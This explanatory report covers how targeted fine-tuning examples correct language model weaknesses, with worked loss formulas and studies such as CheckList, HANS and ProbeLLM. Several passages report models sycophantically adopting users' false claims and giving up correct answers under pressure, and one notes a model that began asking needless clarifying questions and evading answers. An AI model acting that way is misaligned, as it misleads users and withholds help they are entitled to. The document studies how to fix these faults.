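# Expert-written targeted training examples for correcting model weaknesses

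## What targeted training examples are and how training uses them

Targeted training examples are prompts paired with correct answers that people write or select to correct one recurring mistake in a language model, the kind of program that produces the text in a chatbot. One such mistake is accepting a user's false claim about a fact the model otherwise gives correctly. For example, a user might write that a mile is 1.8 kilometres and ask how long a ten-mile walk is. The model agrees and answers 18 kilometres, although it gives the right figure, about 1.6, when a user asks only for the length of a mile.

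A targeted example for this mistake contains the user's original message, including the false figure, and the answer the model should have given: "A mile is about 1.6 kilometres, not 1.8, so a ten-mile walk is about 16 kilometres." Developers add this pair and others like it to the model's training data, and training makes the model more likely to give that answer.

The mile example is invented, but the failure mode behind it (a kind of error that a model makes repeatedly under describable conditions) is common enough to have a name. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) defines factual sycophancy as accepting a statement that the model would reject if the user did not seem to believe it. In the experiments, factual questions came with a user's assertion in favour of a wrong answer. When the prompt also cited an apparently reliable source on the other side, models followed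 the source more often than the user, which suggests that they consider both claims but give the user's too much weight. An intervention that reduced the sycophancy also made models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. The writer of the mile example therefore aims to correct this error without making the model disbelieve users in general.

### Tokens, pretraining and fine-tuning

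A language model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens. A common word is often one token, and a rarer word is often several. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on a model it built from scratch, gives a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict each token in a body of text from the ones before it. Microsoft AI used 30 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books, papers and news for its main pretraining run. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage, but early pretrained models had no explicit way of following instructions, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was developed to fill this gap. It further trains an existing model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. Targeted examples are normally used at this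 stage.

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the target answer. The model has parameters $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts, and assigns each target token a probability given the prompt and the target tokens so far. The fine-tuning loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, write the same quantity for the whole answer, $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, and average it over the data. The two forms agree because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the log of a product is the sum of the logs.

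The sum includes only the answer's tokens. *CaPtain* (2026) fine-tunes a small model to control robots, using about 26,000 examples generated by AI coding agents, and it counts only the agent's own tokens. In the mile example, training therefore teaches the model to answer correctly when the user's message contains the false figure, not to produce that message.

Suppose the model has reached "A mile is about 1." and gives the token "6" a probability of only 0.05, because it favours "8". That token adds $-\ln 0.05$, about 3.0, to the loss. If the model then gives "kilometres" a probability of 0.95, that token adds only about 0.05, so nearly all of the loss comes from the token the model was about to get wrong.

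In each update, the training algorithm calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. The model gives every candidate token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The upward push on the target token's score equals one minus its probability, so the push is 0.95 for "6" and 0.05 for "kilometres". After the update, "6" is somewhat more likely in that position. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the other tokens become less likely overall, especially "8".

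The update changes parameters that the model also uses for every other prompt, rather than adding a rule, so some other answers will change too. The model may start correcting other false conversions, as intended, but it may also start disputing true statements that it should accept. A single pair is consistent with both "check the user's figures" and "contradict the user", so further examples have to be chosen to distinguish the two.

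A plain sum over tokens also gives long answers more weight than short ones, such as the one-sentence correction above. For this reason, Chen, Parker and colleagues average over tokens in *Thomson*, a report on models that Thomson Reuters developed for legal, tax and journalistic work.

### Who counts as an expert

An expert can be a specialist in the subject, a professional writer, or a researcher who understands how the model fails. The writer of the mile example needs to have noticed that the model can produce the correct figure but abandons it when contradicted, because someone who has noticed this will keep the false claim in the prompt. The writer doesn't need to be an authority on measurement. A physicist asked for "examples about miles" might write twenty correct conversions that the model could already do.

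Specialists are worth paying for when a wrong answer looks right to everyone else. Chen and colleagues had specialists question an early model on subjects including law, medicine, history and contested political topics. Following a public set of principles for AI behaviour, the specialists edited answers that needed small repairs and rewrote those with faulty conclusions or framing. Tone is more a job for writers. In its style guide, Microsoft AI asks for warmth without sycophancy and bars emojis as list headers, though it enforced the guide with automated graders and a reward model rather than example answers from writers. In practice the roles mix. At Thomson Reuters, subject experts also found faults in data collection plans and proposed new training tasks.

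### Written answers beside preferences, rubrics and instructions

A written answer gives the model the very words to produce. A preference judgement only ranks. An annotator sees two answers to the mile question, one with 18 kilometres and one with 16, and marks the second as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training on such pairs, uses the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

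where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $p_{\text{ref}}$ the model before this stage, $\beta$ a constant that limits how far the model may move, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the two answers counts. Chen and colleagues point out that both can therefore become less probable while the loss improves, provided the rejected one falls faster, and they add a fine-tuning term on the preferred answer to hold it up.

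Their specialists' rewrites entered training this way, each paired as the preferred answer with the model's original answer as the rejected one. A written answer can therefore always serve as preference data. Choosing between two of the model's answers can't always replace writing one, because if the model gets the mile wrong in both, the annotator has no correct answer to choose.

Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human preference costs about $1.30 and a model-made one costs one or two cents. On general helpfulness, the model-made preferences did at least as well as the human ones at every budget where they trained on both. They did not test answers that experts had written to correct a particular fault, so their prices are little help in weighing such answers against cheaper preferences.

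A grading rubric lists what a good answer must do. For the mile it might require the figure 1.6, a plain statement that 1.8 is wrong, and a correct conversion. A judge, usually another model, checks the trained model's own attempts against the list. Rubrics are used in reinforcement learning. In a series of articles for O'Reilly, Sharon Zhou explains that in reinforcement learning the model tries things and gets feedback on which attempts were better, while in fine-tuning it imitates examples of good behaviour. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes prompts with about 22 criteria each, where an answer earns a reward only if it meets every one. A rubric can reward a good answer that nobody thought of writing. But if all the attempts fail, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

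An instruction such as "correct any false figure in the user's message" doesn't change the model's parameters, so it works only while it is in the prompt. Reflection AI wanted its model, Beam, to identify itself correctly without such an instruction, so it fine-tuned Beam on examples about its identity. Half of the examples included the company's standard instructions, and the other half included a generic sentence about being a helpful assistant.

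### The steps of the method

1. Diagnose: find the conditions under which the model fails, and those under which it does not.
2. Write: pair prompts that meet those conditions with the right answers.
3. Mix: combine the targeted examples with general ones into one training mixture.
4. Train: fine-tune the model on the mixture.
5. Test: try new cases of the failure, and check that older abilities survive.
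6. Repeat: go back to the first step with whatever still fails.

Models can do much of this work. For *Motif 3* (2026), another recent language model, the developers had a preliminary model pick out failure-prone decisions in unsuccessful attempts at multi-step tasks. They then generated related cases, obtained corrected actions for them, and added the results to the fine-tuning data for the final model. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) gets its target answers without a human author. It adds a line to an ordinary question in which the user favours a wrong option, and uses the model's answer to the unaltered question as the target. This method would suit the mile case, where the model already has the fact, but it doesn't help when the model's answer to the unaltered question is also wrong.

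The last step exists partly because corrections can cause new faults. Reflection AI trained Beam on tasks that required it to ask a simulated user for missing details, and Beam began to ask needless questions in ordinary conversation. The company then added two graders to its reinforcement learning. One penalised unnecessary content, such as these questions, and the other penalised evasions, such as asking for clarification instead of answering.

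### Written answers in the post-training of 2025 and 2026

Post-training, the work that follows pretraining, once began with people writing answers. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes the 2022 recipe for InstructGPT, which started with fine-tuning on these human demonstrations. The recipe then trained a second model, called a reward model, on human comparisons so that it could score answers, and used reinforcement learning against those scores. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the main step, and fine-tuning became a way to prepare the model for it and refine the results. In 2026, several laboratories have trained separate specialist models and merged them into one.

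People still contribute, but often by doing something other than writing answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as tasks done by the company's crowd workers. Microsoft AI had experts write prompts with complicated constraints, which it found useful for getting instruction-following started, and relied on synthetic data for coverage. Its later fine-tuning stage used answers from its own specialist models. NVIDIA describes as synthetic the fine-tuning data for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which covers code, mathematics, science and other fields.

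Reflection AI's account of Beam shows most clearly what is left for targeted examples. The company ran reinforcement learning for four weeks and generated more than 100 million attempts. Yet for each principle that it trained this way in the model responsible for Beam's conduct, it first included "a small amount of targeted SFT data to seed the desired behavior". The reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does some of the time. If a behaviour appears in a fraction $\pi$ of attempts and has an advantage $g$ in reward, Reflection AI models the growth of its log-odds $L$ as

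$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1-\pi),$$

with $\kappa\eta$ a constant of the training set-up. By this formula a behaviour that appears once in a thousand attempts grows about ninety times more slowly than one that appears once in ten. A few examples that lift it from the first level to the second save a great deal of reinforcement learning.

Beam's early versions, for instance, rarely declined to answer a factual question. The developers built a fine-tuning set in which about two thirds of the answers were abstentions and a third were correct answers. All of them came from an earlier version of Beam, which the developers sampled 16 times per question at six levels of reasoning effort. A human expert would have been poorly suited to write these examples, because the right response depends on what this model knows. The examples made up 0.91 per cent of the fine-tuning mixture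 by count and 0.03 per cent by tokens. They did not fully fix the problem. Before reinforcement learning, 41 per cent of the test questions on which the model abstained at low effort became wrong answers at high effort; afterwards the figure was 12 per cent. People wrote some of the identity examples, alongside model-generated ones, and that set was smaller, at 0.48 per cent of examples and 0.01 per cent of tokens.

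Thomson Reuters went further and dropped the separate fine-tuning stage. Chen and colleagues found that this stage could quickly degrade general ability, even with a broad mixture that included generic data. They kept imitation as a term inside the preference loss. In their first general preference stage, they set the term's weight separately for each collection of examples, making it large where the facts or the format allow little variation and small or zero where good answers can differ. The mile example would belong in a collection with a large weight.

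## Diagnosing a weakness before writing anything

A complaint such as "the model is too agreeable" is too vague to write good targeted examples from. Users who say this may have seen the model praise a weak essay or accept a false figure, as in the mile example. These faults need different prompts and different answers. Diagnosis narrows the complaint to a specific failure under conditions someone else could reproduce. It should also establish whether the model lacks an ability or merely fails to use it, because that largely determines how many examples a correction will take.

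### From a pile of errors to a stated condition

Diagnosis begins with collecting wrong answers and grouping them by the cause of the error. Grouping by topic is mostly unhelpful. For example, a model might use a user's wrong figure for the length of a mile in one answer and a user's wrong date for a treaty in another. These answers belong together because in both the model had the right fact but used the user's instead. Grouping by topic would separate them and put the mile answer with other mistakes about distance, including plain arithmetic slips.

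*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of grouping. It distinguishes a failure mode from a failure case, which is a single input that the model gets wrong. A language model describes how each wrong answer differs from the right one. The system adds this description to the question, turns the combined text into a vector (a list of numbers, similar for similar texts) and looks for clusters. Without the description, the clusters would tend to follow subject matter. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) sorts errors by prompting a model to name the skill missing from each wrong answer.

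A cluster still doesn't show exactly where the weakness begins and ends. To find that boundary, Huang and colleagues take failures near the edge of a cluster and pair each with the most similar question that the model answered correctly. A person can do the same by hand. If the model uses 1.8 kilometres for a mile but corrects 40, the false figure has to be plausible for the failure to occur. If the model also corrects the figure when the user adds "is that right?", the user has to mention it in passing. The failure can then be described precisely: the user mentions a plausible but false figure while asking for something else, and the model uses it, although it gives the right figure when asked directly. A colleague could write new cases from that description and expect the model to fail most of them.

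ProbeLLM also searches for new errors, starting from the questions in existing tests. It divides its effort between questions on unexplored topics and small variations on questions that the model has already failed. When it has to choose which earlier question $v$ to build on, among those derived from a question $u$, it picks the one with the highest value of

$$\hat p(v) + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}},$$

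where $N$ counts the new questions tried from a given starting point, $\hat p(v)$ is the fraction of those tried from $v$ that the model failed, and $\beta$ sets how much weight to give to neglected questions. Models write the questions, using web search and code to check the answers. The system keeps to questions with a checkable answer, because a mistake in the answer key would look like a failure of the model. A complaint about tone still needs a person to read the answers.

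Grok 4.1 Fast failed 47 per cent of the questions that ProbeLLM developed from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. ProbeLLM searches for questions that a model will fail, so its error rates don't measure how often the model would fail in ordinary use.

### Building the challenge set

A challenge set contains many cases that meet the stated condition. It also needs neighbouring cases in which the old behaviour was right, or a model that contradicts everybody will score perfectly. An influential way to build such sets came from software engineering. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a grid with one row for each ability, such as handling negation or the order of events, and one column for each of three kinds of test:

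- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers. A program that rates the sentiment of text should not call "The food is not poor" negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint to an airline.
- A directional expectation test makes a change whose effect is known. Adding "You are lame" to a message should not make its rating more positive.

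The invariance and directional tests compare two outputs of the same model, so they work on unlabelled text. In the mile example, an invariance test could change the walk to a drive. A directional test could replace the user's 1.8 with 1.6, and the answer should then no longer include the correction.

CheckList users write templates with slots, such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", and fill the slots from word lists and a language model's suggestions, so one template gives hundreds of test cases. Ribeiro and colleagues used such tests on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models fine-tuned on film reviews. BERT was 91.5 per cent accurate and RoBERTa 93.9 per cent accurate on the standard test reviews that contained a negation. Yet BERT misjudged 84.8 per cent of sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". RoBERTa misjudged only 7.2 per cent of those, but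 30.2 per cent of sentences in which a neutral clause separated the negation from the praise. So "bad at negation" would have been too vague a diagnosis for either model, and wrong for RoBERTa on the first kind of sentence.

The method also helped people who knew their system well. In a five-hour session, the Microsoft team behind a commercial sentiment product devised about 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs they had not known about, even though they already had their own benchmark for negation. In a separate study, 18 participants spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help wrote 5.8 tests on average and found 2.2 bugs that they rated worth fixing. Those with CheckList's list of abilities and its templates wrote 13.5 tests and found 6.2 such bugs. Those with only the list found 5.5, so the list accounted for most of the increase in bugs found.

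### Looking for gaps in the data

CheckList examines only what a model does. A developer can also look for the weakness in the data, before any training. Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data*, describe GoalCover, a Microsoft system for this purpose. The developer states a goal, such as a medical assistant for clinicians. A language model asks which specialties it should cover and what safety warnings it should give, then splits the goal into subgoals narrow enough to judge one at a time. Next, a model scores every training example against every subgoal, from 0 for irrelevant to 1 for a direct demonstration, and explains each score. The coverage of subgoal $s$ in a dataset of $N$ examples is the average score,

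$$\bar A(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A(x_i, y_i, s).$$

When scores fall below a threshold, a model reads the explanations for them, summarises what is missing and recommends material to add. It can also generate examples to fill the gap.

To check the scores, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues deleted examples containing certain keywords from three public datasets. When they removed health bills from a set of summaries of US legislation, coverage of healthcare terminology fell from 0.232 to 0.022, while coverage of general summarising stayed near 0.77. Across six such deletions, the targeted subgoals lost an average of 25.6 per cent of their score and the others lost 2.1 per cent. Nobody trained a model on the reduced data, so the deletions tested only the scorer. They also used obvious keywords, which leave gaps that are easier to detect than subtle ones. The scores of the unaltered datasets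 may be more useful to a developer. One medical dataset scored 0.068 for cardiology before any deletion, so anyone planning a cardiology assistant would know to look for a different dataset.

A second experiment did train a model, Qwen-3-14B, to summarise financial reports by reinforcement learning. Another model graded the summaries from 1 to 5. Training on 9,216 unfiltered reports gave a score of 3.77, and training on the 4,375 that GoalCover judged relevant gave 4.12. Adding 2,209 model-generated examples aimed at the gaps raised the score to 4.20. The evidence for filtering is stronger, since filtering raised the score for all ten types of report that the researchers examined separately. Adding the generated examples to the filtered data raised the score for one type, left three unchanged and lowered six. The researchers did not compare the filtered set with a random selection of 4,375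 reports, so part of the gain from filtering could have come from training on a smaller set.

A developer has to test the model to find its weaknesses, because a gap in the fine-tuning data isn't always a weakness of the model. A model may have learned enough cardiology in pretraining to need no examples of it during fine-tuning, or it may have seen thousands of examples and still get cardiology questions wrong.

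### Missing ability or unused ability

The easiest check is to ask the model directly for the knowledge it seems to lack. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) did this in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, using questions that rest on false premises. Four large models of the time, including GPT-3, compared the sizes when asked whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, but all four correctly answered no when asked whether tigers lay eggs. Hu and colleagues concluded that the models had the knowledge but did not apply it. Twenty annotators then wrote false-premise questions, explained what was wrong with each and edited it into a sound question to make a contrast pair. After training on 256 of the false-premise questions, models with more than a billion parameters could tell false premises from true ones with over 70 per cent accuracy.

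The balance between missing and unused knowledge is different in larger models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using questions that a model wrote and checked. They count a fact as encoded if the model can produce it in response to at least one of two prompts that reproduce the passage around it. They count it as known only if the model correctly answers all four of the ordinary questions they ask about it. Two of the four reverse the direction. For example, one question might be which band first played at a certain club, and the reverse would be which club a certain band first played at. To pass a prompt or question, the model must get more than half of its gradable answers right.

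GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. Calderon and colleagues recommend more pretraining data or a larger model for facts that are not encoded, and post-training for facts that the model cannot recall. In the mile example, the model recalls the fact without difficulty and then defers to the user, so neither more facts nor better recall is the obvious fix.

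Direct questions work for finding gaps in a model's factual knowledge, but they work less well for skills such as tracking who did what to whom, which a model may use in one task and not use in another. Researchers have used training itself as the diagnostic test for these skills.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, give a model a small dose of a challenge set and see how it responds. They start with a model that does well on an ordinary test and badly on a challenge set. They fine-tune it on a few challenge examples, then measure it again on both tests, using challenge examples that it did not train on. Three results are possible:

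- **The gap closes.** The model does well on the challenge set and stays good at the original task. It could handle such cases all along, and its training data had lacked them.
- **Nothing changes.** The model cannot adapt to the challenge even after some exposure, which points to a weakness of the model itself.
- **The original task suffers.** Whatever happens on the challenge set, the model has learned something that conflicts with its first training data. The two datasets may have different proportions of answers, or one may contain a giveaway pattern that the other lacks.

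Most of the experiments used natural language inference, a task in which the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The usual training set is MultiNLI (MNLI), for which crowd workers wrote hypotheses for given premises. Other researchers had already built challenge sets by applying simple rules to such pairs, so no expert wrote these examples one by one. The results below are for ESIM, a model that predates BERT and learned the task from MNLI alone.

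| Challenge set | What the rule does | After fine-tuning on challenge examples | Original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 100 examples close over 90% of the gap | Stays high |
| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | 100 examples close over 90% of the gap | Stays high |
| Spelling errors | Misspells a word | Little improvement | Unaffected |
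| Length mismatch | Adds "and true is true" five times to the premise | Little improvement | Unaffected |
| Numerical reasoning | Makes pairs with quantities in them | 100 examples close the whole gap | Falls substantially |

One hundred examples are less than 0.03 per cent of the MNLI training data. A second model, which compares the words of the two sentences while ignoring their order, showed the same three patterns, but it needed 750 examples for numerical reasoning.

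Liu and colleagues tested whether ESIM struggled with misspellings because it read whole words, which makes a misspelt word an unknown one. They built a version that also read individual letters, but it hardly improved either, so the weakness was not just in how the model read words. The length result deserves less weight, because ESIM started only 2.5 points worse on that challenge set.

The success on numerical reasoning was misleading. A model can't learn to reason about quantities from 100 sentence pairs, and ESIM didn't need to, because three crude rules were enough to score above 80 per cent on that set. For instance, about 35 per cent of the set's hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95 per cent of those had the answer "neither". A model that learns this pattern will do well on the challenge set and worse on ordinary sentences.

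Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in reading comprehension. They used Adversarial SQuAD, in which a program adds a distracting sentence to each passage. Fine-tuning one model on 400 of these examples closed more than 60 per cent of the gap but lowered its score on the original test by about 7 per cent. The distracting sentence always came last, so the model had probably learned to ignore the end of the passage.

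The same suspicion applies to the two clear successes. A model can handle every "and true is true" by learning to skip those four words, which also appear in the test examples. The experiment shows that the fault was easy to remove on that challenge set, but not that the model handles overlapping words better in general, which would take a test with different sentences.

### HANS and the question of word order

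In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced a more demanding test, a challenge set called HANS. They suspected that models trained on MNLI were judging inference by shortcuts, so they wrote examples on which those shortcuts give wrong answers. The broadest shortcut, lexical overlap, is to judge that a hypothesis follows whenever all its words appear in the premise. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor". A narrower version requires the words to form an unbroken run in the premise, so "The doctor near the actor danced" implies "The actor danced". The narrowest requires them to form a complete grammatical unit, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies "The artist slept".

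The researchers designed ten templates for each shortcut, five where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it does not. A program then filled each template with 1,000 different sets of words. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that combine sensibly in either order. "The student read the book" would have been a poor choice, because a model could reject "The book read the student" just because it is odd.

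BERT scored about 84 per cent on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", it scored zero. People also found HANS harder than MNLI, with crowd workers averaging 76 per cent and three linguists 97 per cent. But the crowd workers made errors about equally often in both directions, whereas the models almost always predicted that the hypothesis followed. The shortcut appeared again in *UNMASK* (2026), where BERT trained in the ordinary way averaged 9.5 per cent on the pairs where lexical overlap misleads, though its three runs differed widely.

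An obvious explanation is the training data. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI examples that support the lexical overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, only the premise contains a negation, so a model could handle them by learning a second shortcut about the word "not". Other researchers' tests had also shown that BERT could match verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object. It seems that training on MNLI didn't require BERT to use the grammar it already had.

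McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates to MNLI, about 8 per cent of its original size. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its performance on MNLI did not drop. The model that ignores word order still failed wherever order mattered, a clear case of a missing ability that no number of examples could have supplied. BERT's success is harder to interpret because its training and test sentences came from the same templates. When the researchers withheld some templates from training, BERT handled some new sentence types but scored zero on others.

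### Two hypotheses and 1,215 examples

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) turned the disagreement about BERT into two hypotheses with different predictions. The missed connection hypothesis is that BERT already represents the relevant grammar but has seen too few examples showing that inference depends on it, so a few examples of one construction should also improve its performance on others. The representational inadequacy hypothesis is that BERT's representations lack some of the grammar, so it would have to learn each construction separately, from larger sets of examples, with little transfer between them.

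To test this, the researchers wrote a program that swaps the subject and object of suitable sentences in MNLI and labels each new sentence as not following from the original. For example, it turns "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" into "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". The results were often silly, and some labels were wrong, since "The buyer met the seller" does imply "The seller met the buyer". The researchers made sets of 101, 405 and 1,215 examples and added each set to the 297,000 ordinary training examples. The largest set made up about 0.4 per cent of the resulting mixture.

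The table gives BERT's average accuracy on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap misleads. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Type of sentence | No added examples | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types together | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Subject and object swapped | 0.19 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prepositional phrases | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Relative clauses | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
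| Conjunctions | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Passives | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 0.84 throughout. The first 405 examples produced nearly all of the improvement, and tripling the number added little. None of the added sentences were chosen for their relative clauses, yet BERT became much better at recognizing that "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" does not imply "The banker called the tourists". The missed connection hypothesis predicts this result.

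Some of the gain came from BERT becoming less likely overall to predict that a hypothesis follows. Excluding the swaps, accuracy on lexical-overlap pairs where the hypothesis does follow fell from 0.96 to 0.77, and accuracy on all of HANS rose only from 0.57 to 0.62. But this can't explain all of the gain, because BERT could also distinguish relative-clause pairs where the hypothesis follows from those where it doesn't. With 1,215 examples, it was right on 89 per cent of the former and 83 per cent of the latter.

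The added examples did not fix BERT's errors on passives. BERT had accepted nearly every hypothesis before the training. Afterwards, its accuracy was 13 per cent where the hypothesis does not follow and 67 per cent where it does, which is worse than guessing on average. The examples may have made matters worse, because they made BERT less likely to accept a hypothesis that swaps two nouns, and a passive sentence swaps the nouns of its active equivalent without changing the meaning. Training on 1,215 rule-made passive examples did not help either, leaving accuracy on these sentences at 1 per cent. Min and colleagues suggest that representational inadequacy may be the right explanation for passives and that BERT would need far more examples of them.

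The form of the examples mattered as much as their number. When the researchers kept MNLI's original premise and swapped the nouns only in the hypothesis, 1,215 examples brought accuracy to 0.44 instead of 0.73. Randomly shuffling the words and assigning random labels brought no reliable improvement. A failed trial with a few hundred examples is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because a different set of examples might have worked. Success on constructions absent from the examples is much better evidence that the model already had the ability.

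These findings are all about classifiers that choose between two or three labels. Later experiments that varied the amount of training data for chat models give a better idea of how much is needed today, but the distinction between missing and unused abilities still applies to current models.

### Failures that survive reinforcement learning

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Where RL Breaks*, look for what a model still cannot do after reinforcement learning, then try to supply it beforehand. They locate the failures by searching the model's own attempts for telltale phrases. For each phrase $g$ of three to six tokens, they calculate how often an attempt containing it ends in a correct answer:

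$$a(g) = \Pr[\text{the answer is correct} \mid g \text{ appears in the attempt}].$$

The method discards rare phrases, merges near-duplicates and keeps the phrases with the lowest values. For OLMo2-1B, a small model with public training data, the lowest-valued phrases on school mathematics problems included "Let's recheck" and "there's a mistake". Phrases from such a list appeared in about 7 per cent of attempts late in training. Those attempts succeeded 24 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent for the rest. The phrases may not cause the failures, but they mark points from which the model seldom recovers.

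Reinforcement learning did little to fix these particular points. Over 210 training steps, OLMo2-1B's overall accuracy on its training problems rose from 0.2 to 47 per cent, but the fraction of attempts containing a failure phrase stayed between 5 and 7 per cent. The model could often find the right answer to the same problem, since for 46 per cent of the problems where at least one of the five attempts contained a failure phrase, another attempt was correct.

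Wang and Chen distinguish missing skills from unproductive behaviours. When a skill is missing, the model gets stuck on a specific operation, such as inverting a matrix. In an unproductive behaviour, the model has the skills it needs but misuses them, typically by saying it will check its work and then repeating itself without progress. OLMo2-1B had seen "let's recheck" many times in its training data but had not learned what to do next.

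Their repair is targeted continued pretraining, which means more next-token training on selected text before reinforcement learning starts. They search public pretraining data for the failure phrases, take a passage of about 2,000 tokens around each match, and train on 35 million tokens of these passages, which takes 16 updates of the model. Nobody writes new text for this. The 35 million tokens are far more than this report's other examples use, but a thousand to ten thousand times fewer than in a typical mid-training stage, the reasoning-heavy training that many developers now insert after pretraining.

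The repair seemed to work well for missing skills. Qwen3-4B failed all 56 attempts that contained "the inverse of A" before the repair, and succeeded in about half of 2,219 such attempts afterwards. OLMo2-1B's attempts that contained "Let's recheck" went only from 5.6 to 6.3 per cent correct, while the phrase became almost four times as common. A textbook passage can demonstrate how to invert a matrix, but it can't show the model what went wrong in its own solution to a different problem. This difference between missing skills and rechecking is plausible, but the evidence for it is a few phrases picked for their extreme failure rates. In two Qwen3-4B runs where Wang and Chen measured all the phrases used to retrieve the text, success fell slightly after the repair, from 41 to 37 per cent in one and from 37 to 32 per cent in the other.

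The repair had a small effect on final accuracy. On the school mathematics test, OLMo2-1B gained most over a control dataset when the repair came before mid-training. After reinforcement learning, it then averaged 38.2 per cent over three runs, against 36.2 with the control, which was the same amount of text retrieved with neutral phrases such as "step 1". The model reached 37.4 per cent with no extra training, and Wang and Chen treat the 0.8-point difference between this and the repaired model as noise. At that stage, the choice of text mattered more than whether the model was trained on extra text. When the repair came after mid-training, the model scored 60.6 per cent, against 60.0 with the control text and 59.3 with no extra training. More text did not help. Qwen3-4B's average on eight mathematics and science tests, measured before reinforcement learning, fell from 37.5 to 18.8 per cent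 with a billion retrieved tokens.

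## Writing examples that isolate one failure

A writer who knows exactly when a model fails can still write examples that teach it the wrong lesson. If twenty examples all contain a false figure and every answer corrects it, the model can get them all right by correcting any user who states a figure. It can also rely on the word "miles" if every message contains it, or on length if every message is short. These rules are shortcuts like the ones HANS exposed in BERT, and training reinforces them as long as they produce the target answers.

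The remedy is to write contrast pairs, which are nearly identical prompts that need different answers. What the two prompts share can't explain why their answers differ, so the model has to use the part that changed.

### What one-sided examples teach

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used a training set of greatest common divisor problems, following an earlier study by Azarbal and colleagues. In every example, the user gives the correct answer and the model confirms it. Models trained on such data learn to confirm wrong answers too, because none of the examples includes a user's mistake.

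Examples in which the user is always wrong cause the opposite problem. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models on examples that rewarded keeping a correct answer under pressure, on examples that rewarded giving up a wrong one, and then on both. Two small models, not people, wrote the examples by discussing trivia questions and producing several alternative replies at each turn. The researchers scored each reply by the correct answers in it and in the conversation that followed, then formed preference pairs in which the higher-scoring reply was preferred.

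The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B, averaged over three runs. In the misinformation test, another model argued for a false answer. In the other test, the user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?" to every answer, right or wrong.

| Training examples | Adopts misinformation | Accuracy before "Are you sure?" | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 73% | 40% |
| Accepting only | 86% | 65% | 56% |
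| Resisting only | 15% | 44% | 43% |
| Both, in balance | 23% | 73% | 73% |

The model trained to resist did best on the misinformation test, but its average accuracy before any challenge had fallen to 44 per cent, with wide variation between runs. It also did badly on a test in which half the challenges were correct and the model should have changed its answer in those cases. On that test, balanced training raised average accuracy across three models from 49 to 64 per cent.

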